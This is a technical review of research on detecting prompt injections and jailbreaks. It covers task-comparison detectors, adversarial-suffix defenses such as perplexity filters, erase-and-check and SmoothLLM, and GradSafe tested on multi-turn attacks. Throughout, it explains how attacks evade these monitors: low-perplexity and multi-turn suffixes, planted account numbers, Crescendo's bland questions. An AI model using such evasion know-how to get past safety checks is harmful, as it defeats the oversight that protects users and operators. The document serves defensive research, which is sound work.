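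Wang, Zhang and Gu found that short summaries can hide the difference between an embedded instruction and the user's request. In AgentDojo, some attacks ask for the most expensive hotel when the user wanted the cheapest, and a summary of a few words reduces both to something like "book hotel". PromptSleuth can also merge writing an email with sending one. The researchers recommend that operators state more precisely what the model may do, and suggest adding a second detector that looks for suspicious wording. More precise instructions would help with differences that the operator thought of in advance.

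Even a perfect comparison with the user's request would miss some attacks. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, but an attacker has replaced the account number on the bill with their own. The comparison would find nothing wrong with paying that account, because the request doesn't contain the correct number. The agent could check the number against earlier payments to the electricity company, but it would need records that are in neither the request nor the bill.

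Some evidence suggests that detectors can handle attacks closely related to the task. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on attacks that matched the subject and style of a long document and tried to change the model's answer, for example by adding an advertisement or a false error message. When the task was to summarize government reports, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of the simpler attacks from 86% to 6%. Its rules cover additions to an answer as well as new actions, which probably helped. But a user who wants a summary clearly didn't ask for an advertisement, so these attacks were easier to recognize than a wrong account number.

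An attacker can also put an instruction inside a sentence that the user needs, and CAD must then keep or delete the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation because working with sentences keeps the detector fast, and they suggest locating injections more precisely in future. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a detector that judges individual tokens and can delete part of a sentence. Rennervate looks for patterns in the model's attention instead of comparing tasks, partly because an injected instruction, such as a request to print a single word, can look entirely harmless.

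### Vague requests and harmless errands

If a user asks an agent to do everything on the to-do list in an email, the request gives a detector almost nothing to compare the instructions with, because the email defines the task. IntentGuard would flag every item, since they all come from untrusted text. Kang and colleagues reply that the only secure way to support such requests is for the user to mark the relevant data as trusted. The user is then responsible for the decision, and is protected only if they read the list closely enough to notice an item that doesn't belong.

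A broad description of an assistant's job causes similar trouble for PromptSleuth. If the operator describes the model only as an office assistant, most things an attacker could want are related to its task. Wang, Zhang and Gu report that their results hold with general instructions, but also write that their detector "strongly depends on the quality and precision of the system prompt". The second statement seems more relevant to assistants with many tools, which can't have a narrow job description.

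The assumption can also fail when a harmless instruction has nothing to do with the task. In one AgentDyn case, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, but the agent's context also contained an email from Alice asking for a new light bulb and giving her account login so the agent could pay. AgentWatcher flagged the email, although the agent was only verifying a code to complete the pencil order. Wang, Zou and colleagues say that such cases may be impossible to classify without knowing how far to trust the sender. Many people would also be suspicious of Alice's email, but the agent wasn't acting on it. IntentGuard would have had no reason to flag it as long as the model didn't list the light bulb among its instructions.

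### Requests from earlier turns

The published tests of these four detectors don't include conversations with several user turns. Liu and colleagues gave CAD one request with each document, and PromptSleuth classified single prompts. AgentWatcher and IntentGuard ran alongside agents that took many steps, but each run served one request. The user's task therefore stayed the same throughout a run, whereas it can change with every message in a conversation.

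Suppose the user first asks for a summary of the bill and three turns later writes, "OK, go ahead and pay it." A detector that uses the first request would flag the payment. One that uses only the latest message would have to work out what "it" means. The short reply that triggered the attack on Gemini is even harder to interpret, because "yes" could approve almost any action. An operator could give the detector a summary of the whole conversation as the user's task, but the summary might include a condition that an attacker had planted in one of the assistant's answers.

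AgentWatcher can search everything the agent has retrieved, so in principle it could find an instruction retrieved much earlier. But for long runs, Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest searching only a fixed number of the most recent items to save time. The search would then miss an instruction that takes effect only after it is no longer among those items.

Han and colleagues did place a short harmless conversation before each injection in their tests, but they published in November 2026, after all four detectors had appeared.

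*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) offers indirect evidence that earlier turns can help detection. The paper describes a detector called JDPI and tests it on recorded conversations, counting a conversation as flagged if JDPI flagged any turn. When JDPI scored each user message alone, it flagged 51.2% of the harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of the harmful ones. When it also received the user's earlier messages, the rates fell to 22.0% and 4.2%. JDPI looks for harmful requests from the user, so the result may not carry over to instructions planted in a document. Even with the earlier messages, JDPI is far from usable because it flags more than a fifth of harmless conversations.

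## Adversarial suffixes and the filters built to catch them

CAD, PromptSleuth and AgentWatcher look for an instruction whose meaning they can compare with the user's request. An adversarial suffix usually has no such meaning and is often about 20 tokens of word fragments and stray punctuation.

Wallace and colleagues showed in 2019 that a fixed string at the start or end of an input could make a language model misbehave. Suffixes became a problem for chatbots in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published GCG, a program that searches for them automatically. Their suffixes made models answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and one suffix could work for several requests and models. An attacker could therefore find a suffix using an open model and use it on a closed one. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites success rates of up to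 84% on closed models such as GPT-3.5.

### How a suffix takes effect

In a typical attack, all the harmful content is in the request, and a reviewer who reads only the suffix finds gibberish.

In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) used false but harmless passages to show how much a suffix's effect depends on the text around it. They searched for suffixes that make a model follow a supplied document even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. One passage said that the BBC develops macOS. With both the passage and the suffix, three open models gave the false answer 94% to 99% of the time. When the researchers deleted the passage but kept the suffix, the rate fell to 5% or less. When they put a different name in the passage, the models gave the new name in 59% to 90% of cases. The suffix contained very little of the answer and mostly made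 the models follow whatever the passage said.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how this happens inside a model. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Gemma model and combined them with 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, although each had been optimized on only one request.

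Chat software puts a few control tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. When the researchers blocked the model's attention from the suffix to those tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. In the opposite experiment, they copied the attention output at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

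Attention output combines contributions from all earlier text, so the researchers could calculate how much came from the suffix. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In successful attacks, the request's contribution almost disappeared in the later layers. This may explain why the model stops refusing, since little information about the request reaches the point where the answer begins.

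Suffixes that drew more attention also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match, so attention explains only part of the difference between strong and weak suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to weaken the effect by reducing the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the control tokens by 90%. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. This defense doesn't flag attacks, and only someone who runs the model can apply it.

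### Perplexity filters

The simplest way to detect a suffix is to look for gibberish. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so it can also measure how surprising an existing text is. This measure is called *perplexity*. For a text *X* of *n* tokens,

log PPL(*X*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

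Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10 each, and an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The average negative base-10 log probability is (20 × 1 + 20 × 4)/40 = 2.5, so the perplexity is 10^2.5, or about 316. A filter with a threshold of 100 would flag it. If the same suffix is part of a 2,000-token conversation whose other tokens each have a probability of 1/10, the average is (1,980 × 1 + 20 × 4)/2,000 = 1.03 and the perplexity is about 10.7, so the filter would miss it.

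A windowed filter avoids this dilution by scoring short stretches of text separately. A ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 no matter how long the conversation is.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters with five models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so all of those requests passed. At most 1% of GCG attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one. The filters detect odd text, so the model still has to refuse harmful requests written in ordinary English.

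The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 2% of the whole-prompt filter's alarms would be correct. Jain and colleagues call discarding so many harmless prompts untenable and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defense instead.

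A single typo can give a very short, harmless sentence a perplexity in the same range as an attack's. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, an older language model, while "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, cites measurements in which nearly 90% of GCG suffixes had a perplexity above 1,000.

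Attackers can also search for suffixes with lower perplexity. When Jain and colleagues did this, the suffixes could nearly always pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attacks became much less effective. They concluded that evading the filter might be difficult with the search methods of the time. About six months later, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported suffixes with perplexities well below those of natural prompts on three models. Changing the threshold would not help against these suffixes, because any threshold low enough to flag them would also flag the natural prompts.

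Other attacks use readable text from the start. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which proposes a rival defense, a perplexity filter was the best defense against GCG but failed completely against PAIR, an attack that produces readable prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result from Google's tests on emails retrieved by Gemini, where the filter worked extremely well on unreadable injections and poorly on readable ones. The instruction that Rehberger planted in a document was plain English, so a perplexity filter would have been unlikely to flag it.

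### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues wanted a defense that did not depend on how a suffix looks. Their method, erase-and-check, uses an ordinary safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to a limit of *d* tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method flags the prompt.

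Suppose an attacker adds a 15-token suffix to a harmful request and *d* is 20. After erase-and-check removes 15 tokens, only the original request remains. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, erase-and-check flags the attack. This guarantee holds for every suffix of up to *d* tokens, including ones that nobody has found yet.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the filter is. It covered 92% of the harmful requests in the test with Llama 2 as the filter, and all 120 with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the job. Without erasing, the same DistilBERT filter checked only the full prompt, and 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past it.

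Each additional check can raise another false alarm. Erase-and-check flagged about 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and about 2% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had ChatGPT write those prompts, so the rates may differ for real traffic. Of the defenses later compared in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, erase-and-check was the most effective against three kinds of attack, but it made the system significantly less helpful.

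Erasing from the end works only if the suffix is at the end. To cover a string in the middle of a prompt, erase-and-check has to remove every possible block of up to *d* tokens, which takes roughly *n* × *d* checks for a prompt of *n* tokens. If an attacker could scatter single tokens through the prompt, erase-and-check would have to try removing every combination of up to *d* tokens. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens.

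Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that give up the guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful. It caught over 94% of the attacks and flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, start from the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. Changing about a tenth of a suffix's characters usually made the attack fail. SmoothLLM uses this as follows:

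1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, it randomly changes *q* percent of the characters.
3. The model answers every copy.
4. A classifier decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
5. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with it.

This makes SmoothLLM a response-aware defense, and one that needs *N* answers to every message. If each altered copy has a probability α of defeating the attack, the probability that the vote goes the right way is

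Σ C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With α = 0.8, one copy stops the attack 80% of the time and ten copies stop it 99.4% of the time. But if the attack survives most changes, voting does not help. With α = 0.4, ten copies stop it only 37% of the time.

GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% on Llama 2. Both rates fell below 1% when SmoothLLM replaced random characters in eight or more copies of each prompt. Robey and colleagues later tested two newer suffix attacks, and SmoothLLM reduced their success rates to near zero as well. An attack designed against SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary GCG, although the researchers had to optimize it on an approximation of the defense.

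Readable attacks such as PAIR were harder to stop. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by 60% on average, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Language models, like people, can usually understand a sentence with a few typos, so SmoothLLM's random character changes can leave a readable attack intact.

The changes also damage harmless prompts. With 5% of the characters changed in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. At higher settings, the models sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some classifiers counted this reply as a jailbreak.

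The methods make different assumptions about a suffix:

| Method | Position | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | anywhere, if the rest is short | very surprising |
| Perplexity in windows | anywhere | surprising for at least a short stretch |
| Erase-and-check from the end | at the end | any, up to *d* tokens |
| Erase-and-check with blocks | anywhere, in one piece | any, up to *d* tokens |
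| SmoothLLM | anywhere | any, but a few changed characters must break it |

### Suffixes from an earlier turn

A suffix in the first message is no longer at the end of the text by the second turn. Erase-and-check would remove the newest message first and might reach its limit before it got to the suffix. The block version could find the suffix, but with a history of 2,000 tokens and *d* = 20, it would need about 40,000 checks for every new message. Its guarantee also applies only if the filter recognizes the request as harmful. When the harm depends on context, the newest message looks harmless even without a suffix, so the filter would have to judge it together with the history.

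Whether a suffix still works after the first turn is a separate question, and Ho and colleagues tested it in their October 2026 study. They gave the models the passage, the suffix and a question in the first turn, then asked the same question again in the second and third turns without repeating the passage or suffix. For comparison, they replaced the suffix with a plain written instruction. The table shows how often the models repeated the passage's false answer, counting only cases where both methods had worked in the first turn:

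| Model | Suffix, turn 2 | Suffix, turn 3 | Instruction, turn 2 | Instruction, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.4% | 15.9% | 81.2% | 97.1% |
| Mistral | 87.9% | 87.3% | 77.6% | 73.3% |
| Gemma | 32.4% | 30.6% | 51.8% | 67.6% |

On Llama and Gemma, the effect mostly disappeared when the question came up again, and Llama often corrected itself without being asked to. On Mistral the effect lasted, but the suffix may not be the only reason, because by the second turn the conversation history also contained the model's own false answer.

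The researchers then took cases in which the effect had disappeared and searched for new suffixes that targeted the first and second turns together. These worked in the second turn in 96% of cases on Llama and Gemma and 76% on Mistral. Suffixes from an equally long search that targeted only the first turn worked in 15% of cases on Llama, 40% on Gemma and 53% on Mistral. The experiment had only 25 to 48 cases per model, but it suggests that an operator cannot rely on a suffix losing its effect after the first turn.

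Ho and colleagues studied false statements in documents and did not try to obtain harmful answers, so their figures do not show how long a jailbreak suffix would last. They also tested no defenses, though they call a perplexity filter an obvious one to try. The filter would have to score the first message or the whole history, because the second message is an ordinary question. Erase-and-check would flag nothing, since asking who develops macOS is harmless with or without a suffix.

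### Suffixes in agents

An agent can also pick up a suffix from a file or a tool result. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests command-line agents on multi-step tasks, with instructions planted in places such as files, settings and program output. Across 19 models, an average of 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. The benchmark's software can add GCG suffixes to the planted instructions, but the paper reports no separate success rate for them, so its results do not show whether a suffix makes an injection more effective or harder to detect.

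The paper does show how some general defenses performed on tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to attack. Without a defense, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, reduced this only to about 44%. They received each tool result without the user's task, so they could not check whether an instruction matched what the user wanted.

Paraphrasing every tool result, which Jain and colleagues had tried as a way to destroy suffixes, lowered the attack success rate by 16.3 percentage points on average but raised it for two of the five models. The most effective of these defenses was an instruction to follow only the user's task, with a reminder after every tool result. It reduced the rate to 14.3%, though Nguyen and colleagues tested it on fewer tasks for most of the models. It also made one model, Gemma, noticeably worse at its tasks.

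The actual success rates may be higher than reported. A language model classified which attacks had succeeded, and in a sample that people also checked, it missed 24 of the 60 successful ones. The researchers deliberately included many disputed cases in that sample, so the share missed overall is probably smaller.

### No published test of detection across turns

A literature search found no published test of a detector on suffixes that work only because of earlier turns in the conversation. Ho and colleagues measured this effect across turns but did not use a detector. The tests of perplexity filters, erase-and-check and SmoothLLM used single prompts.

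Researchers have tested detectors on conversations containing other kinds of attack. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) presents BAGEL, which combines several small classifiers trained on single prompts. It reached an F1 of 0.704 on 2,400 conversations from three multi-turn datasets, with each conversation given as one text. The classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, so they processed only part of any longer conversation. GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, also began as a method for single prompts, and researchers later tried it on whole conversations.

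## GradSafe: a single-prompt detector tested on whole conversations

GradSafe, developed by Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), detects harmful prompts by calculating how a chat model would have to change to agree to them. They observed that harmful prompts would require much the same changes to certain parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They suspect that agreeing to these prompts means undoing some of the model's safety training, which isn't necessary for harmless requests such as sharing a cake recipe.

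The original GradSafe paper tested the detector only on single prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, September 2026) applied it to whole conversations. The results were mostly discouraging, but they don't come from a rival group, since Minghong Fang co-wrote both papers.

### Scoring a prompt

GradSafe pairs a prompt *x* with the answer "Sure" and computes the model's loss,

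*L* = −log *p*("Sure" | *x*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives this answer. The less likely the answer, the higher the loss. The gradient of *L* contains one number per parameter, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It therefore also shows how to change the parameters to make "Sure" likelier.

To compare two gradients *a* and *b*, GradSafe uses cosine similarity,

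cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their size. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the typical gradient for harmful prompts was (3, 4). A prompt with the gradient (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and one with the gradient (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

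Xie and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Most of these say little about safety, so GradSafe first selects the useful ones:

1. It computes gradients for two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, each paired with "Sure". The harmless ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.
2. It cuts the gradients into about 2.5 million slices, which are the rows and columns of the model's parameter matrices.
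3. For each slice, it stores the average gradient of the two harmful prompts as the "unsafe" direction.
4. It keeps a slice only if the harmful prompts' average similarity to that direction exceeds the harmless prompts' by more than 1. Since similarity can't exceed 1, the harmless prompts must on average point away from the unsafe direction. About 8% of the slices pass.

For a new prompt, GradSafe computes the similarity in each of these slices and averages the results. Xie and colleagues flagged prompts that scored above 0.25.

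GradSafe needs four example prompts and no further training. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it caught 66.7% of the harmful prompts, and 75.3% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Llama Guard, a classifier fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, caught 39.6% of the harmful prompts, and its flags were correct about as often as GradSafe's.

Two further experiments support the explanation based on safety training. On XSTest, a set of short prompts that includes many hard negatives, Xie and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of performance across thresholds. The chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.936 and the version without safety training scored 0.574, while guessing would score about 0.44. Replacing the paired answer "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered the chat version's score slightly, to 0.914, but using the neutral word "I" lowered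 it to 0.687. The paired answer seems to work if it clearly accepts or refuses the request.

### Sliding a window over a conversation

Sheta and Masoudi kept this scoring rule and changed only the text that it scores. They removed the model's answers, then moved a window of *W* user turns through the conversation, so that one window ended at each turn. The conversation's score is the highest score of any window:

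score = max over *t* of *S*(turns *t* − *W* + 1 to *t*),

where *S* is the GradSafe score of the joined turns. With *W* = 3, a conversation of five user turns has windows that cover turn 1, turns 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. With *W* = 1, the detector is stateless and scores each turn separately. At the other extreme, Sheta and Masoudi joined all the user turns and scored them once.

With the highest score, one suspicious window is enough to flag a conversation, so a long harmless conversation has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless turn independently had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, a ten-turn conversation would have about a 40% chance of being flagged. A fair test therefore needs attacks and harmless conversations of similar length.

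### The test conversations

Most of the attacks came from MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks), a dataset that Li, Han and colleagues (2024) released with *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced testers had up to 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer from a protected model through an ordinary chat window. A second person and a GPT-4o-based classifier then checked the successful attempts. Against one defense, testers succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks, although the automated attacks in that defense's own paper had all failed. MHJ contains 2,912 prompts across 537 conversations, about 5.4 per conversation.

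Testers labeled each MHJ conversation with its main tactic. Only 109 of the 537 are labeled as a series of turns that seem harmless in isolation, while 146 are labeled as direct requests. A detector can therefore do well on MHJ without recognizing much context-dependent harm. Li and colleagues also removed the models' answers before releasing the dataset, so anyone testing a response-aware detector on it has to generate new ones.

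For a second set of attacks, Sheta and Masoudi had a 70-billion-parameter model run Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose gradients they used in the main test. The attacking model pursued 200 harmful goals and succeeded with 149. The other 51 runs failed for a technical reason and left only the original harmful request on record, so the main results exclude them.

The harmless conversations came from *WildChat*, a collection of about a million chats that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), these date from April 2023 to May 2024, so they may not resemble what people ask today's assistants. Sheta and Masoudi sampled 2,000 conversations with the same distribution of lengths as MHJ. They kept those that contained jailbreak templates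 or other adversarial-looking text, because real traffic contains such text too.

They also had 183 synthetic conversations, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The conversations were polished, uncontroversial and mostly two turns long.

### Synthetic and real harmless conversations

With three-turn windows, GradSafe separated the MHJ attacks from the synthetic conversations almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.98. When Sheta and Masoudi replaced the synthetic conversations with WildChat and kept the same attacks, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.76.

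The effect on false alarms was much worse. The threshold with the best F1 on the synthetic test flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.85% of the real conversations from WildChat. The two sets differed in both length and content, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. Some of the WildChat alarms may also have been correct, because the sample contained jailbreak templates.

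Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found the same problem with single prompts. They tested GradSafe and four other detectors on four models, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. GradSafe flagged 9.6% to 28.6% of WildChat prompts, depending on the model. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference to the detectors' false alarms, so mislabeled attacks were not the main cause.

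Setting the threshold on real prompts from ToxicChat brought false alarms closer to the target, but GradSafe then caught fewer attacks. On Mistral, the average catch rate across twelve types of attack fell from 75% to 35%. With a target of 1% false alarms, the average catch rate was 18% to 22% on all four models. On Llama 2, GradSafe had a ROC-AUC of 0.957 for one type of suffix attack, but it caught 81% of these attacks with a 5% target and none with a 1% target.

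Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, also found GradSafe's threshold brittle. GradSafe flagged harmless questions such as how to whittle a knife and how to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Their version adds a second score, computed from the gradient for "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both scores are high. On XSTest, this reduced the false positive rate from 7.1% to 3.3% but increased missed attacks from 5% to 9%. On ToxicChat, their version caught more attacks than GradSafe but had a higher false positive rate, 2.5% against 1.6%. On each test set, the second score therefore reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

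Prompt injection detectors have similar trouble with unfamiliar harmless text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in another agent benchmark. An operator who plans to monitor an agent therefore needs examples of what its tools return.

### Longer windows did worse

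One might expect a detector to need several turns to recognize an attack spread over several turns. On Llama 3.1, however, GradSafe did best when it scored one turn at a time. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each setting, always against the 2,000 WildChat conversations:

| Text scored at once | MHJ, Llama 3.1 | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 | MHJ, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user turn | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
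| 2 user turns | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 user turns | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 user turns | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All user turns | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Even the best setting, one-turn windows, is far from usable. It caught 51% of the MHJ attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

Sheta and Masoudi attribute the decline to *dilution*. A harmful turn may produce a gradient close to the unsafe direction, but the harmless turns around it shift the gradient of the joined text away from that direction. In the example with two parameters, suppose that a harmful turn has exactly the unsafe gradient, (3, 4), and that each harmless turn has the gradient (4, −3). If the gradients added up, the similarity would fall from 1 to 0.71 with one harmless turn and to 0.45 with two. Gradients of real text don't add up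 exactly, but harmless turns would still lower the similarity.

If dilution is the cause, scoring the full history should hurt detection most in long conversations, and it did. For conversations with at least seven user turns, ROC-AUC was 0.86 with either a one-turn or a two-turn window, but 0.74 with the full history.

GradSafe also did better with short windows on the 109 MHJ attacks whose turns seem harmless in isolation, scoring 0.80 with one-turn windows and 0.70 with seven-turn windows. This suggests that many of these attacks include at least one turn that GradSafe can distinguish from ordinary chat, even if a person wouldn't flag it.

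Other detectors have a similar problem. A perplexity filter can miss a short suffix in a long conversation, and Google's researchers found dilution in probes on Gemini's hidden states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) proposes using the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average over the whole text, so that a short harmful passage still affects the score in a long context. Sheta and Masoudi's windows apply the same idea to whole turns.

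### A different model

Sheta and Masoudi repeated the MHJ test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, selecting new parameters and computing a new unsafe direction for that model. Every setting performed close to chance, and the order of the settings reversed, with full history doing best at 0.59. Under the dilution explanation, performance should fall as the text gets longer, but on Qwen it didn't.

The reversal is less certain than the lack of a decline, because the 95% confidence intervals for full history (0.567 to 0.616) and single turns (0.535 to 0.589) overlap. The unsafe direction may also have carried so little information on Qwen that there was hardly anything to dilute. In that case, dilution could still explain the Llama result, but an operator couldn't assume that short windows are best on another model.

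GradSafe's performance on single prompts also varies by model. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, its average ROC-AUC was about 0.94 on Llama 2 and Llama 3 but about 0.80 on Mistral and Vicuna. Thresholds transfer even less well between models. Sheta and Masoudi's threshold from the synthetic test on Llama, when applied to Qwen, flagged 39% to 83% of the WildChat conversations, depending on the window.

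### Three attempted repairs

Sheta and Masoudi tried three ways to improve the three-turn version on Llama:

- **Subtracting the context.** They corrected each window's score for the contribution of its context, in three variants. ROC-AUC fell from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72, apparently because the correction also removed part of the attack signal.
- **Removing harmless directions.** They estimated which gradient directions are typical of harmless conversations and removed them. In a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations, ROC-AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The directions typical of harmless conversation evidently overlap with those that reveal attacks. DART tries a similar correction on hidden states instead of gradients.
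- **Using conversations as references.** They computed the unsafe direction from conversations with several turns instead of single prompts. ROC-AUC went from 0.78 to 0.75.

The last pilot had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the first repair was tested on the full data. None of the three came close to the 0.81 that GradSafe reached by scoring one turn at a time.

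### Why Crescendo scored below ordinary chat

Against successful Crescendo attacks, GradSafe did no better than guessing with one-turn windows. With three-turn windows, its ROC-AUC was 0.31, so a random Crescendo attack scored lower than a random WildChat conversation about 69% of the time. Flagging low scores instead would not help, because the detector would then miss the MHJ attacks and flag the blandest conversations.

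Sheta and Masoudi read the successful attacks and found neutral, formal questions that rarely stated the harmful goal. The harmful content was mostly in the model's answers, which the detector did not process. Real users sometimes write emotionally about violence, illness or family conflicts, and their messages may produce gradients closer to the unsafe direction than the polite questions in a Crescendo attack do.

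Conversation length may also have contributed. The successful Crescendo attacks averaged about three user turns, while the WildChat sample matched the longer MHJ conversations in length and so had more windows that could score high. But Crescendo also scored lower when GradSafe scored each full conversation once, so the number of windows can't fully explain the difference.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. In their test, GradSafe flagged 97% of Crescendo attempts against two GPT-4 models. They counted all attempts, whereas Sheta and Masoudi counted only successful ones. Only 32% of the attempts succeeded against one model and 43% against the other.

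The difference may also lie in how openly the text stated the request. GradSafe flagged 97% of plain harmful prompts in the same study, and the other filters' detection rates for Crescendo were also within about three percentage points of their rates for plain prompts. One would expect this if the Crescendo inputs were about as explicit as the plain prompts. Explicit requests also made a difference in Sheta and Masoudi's data, where adding the 51 plain requests from the failed runs raised the one-turn ROC-AUC from 0.50 to 0.59.

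In the same study, GradSafe flagged 12% of harmless prompts on topics similar to the harmful ones. It was also the slowest of the six filters and took more than five times as long as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

### Detecting an attack without the answers

Sheta and Masoudi left out the model's answers because they wanted to stop an attack before the model produced anything harmful. Stopping it early is especially useful for agents, whose answers can trigger irreversible actions. But leaving out the answers removes much of the evidence of a Crescendo attack, which builds on the model's replies.

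They tested Llama Guard 3 under the same restriction. With three-turn windows, its ROC-AUC was 0.45 on MHJ and 0.15 on successful Crescendo attacks. Llama Guard's developers designed it to classify prompts and answers by type of harmful content, not to infer a hidden intention from the user's side of a conversation. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how it performs in normal use.

Detectors that read the model's answers can miss attacks too. When Xin and colleagues ran Llama Guard on GPT-4 Turbo's answers to Crescendo attempts, it flagged 14% of the answers, although another model judged 32% of the attempts successful.

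Sheta and Masoudi did not test attackers who know about GradSafe and try to lower its score. Crescendo evaded it without any such effort.

### BAGEL on whole conversations and single turns

BAGEL (February 2026), which averages the scores of small classifiers trained on single prompts, offers another comparison between scoring a conversation whole and in pieces. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* reports both approaches on its 2,400 test conversations, about half of them attacks. In the turn-by-turn version, BAGEL flagged a conversation if it flagged any turn:

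| Classifiers used | Text scored at once | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | whole conversation | 10.6% | 74.8% | 0.660 |
| 5 | one turn | 5.4% | 89.4% | 0.648 |
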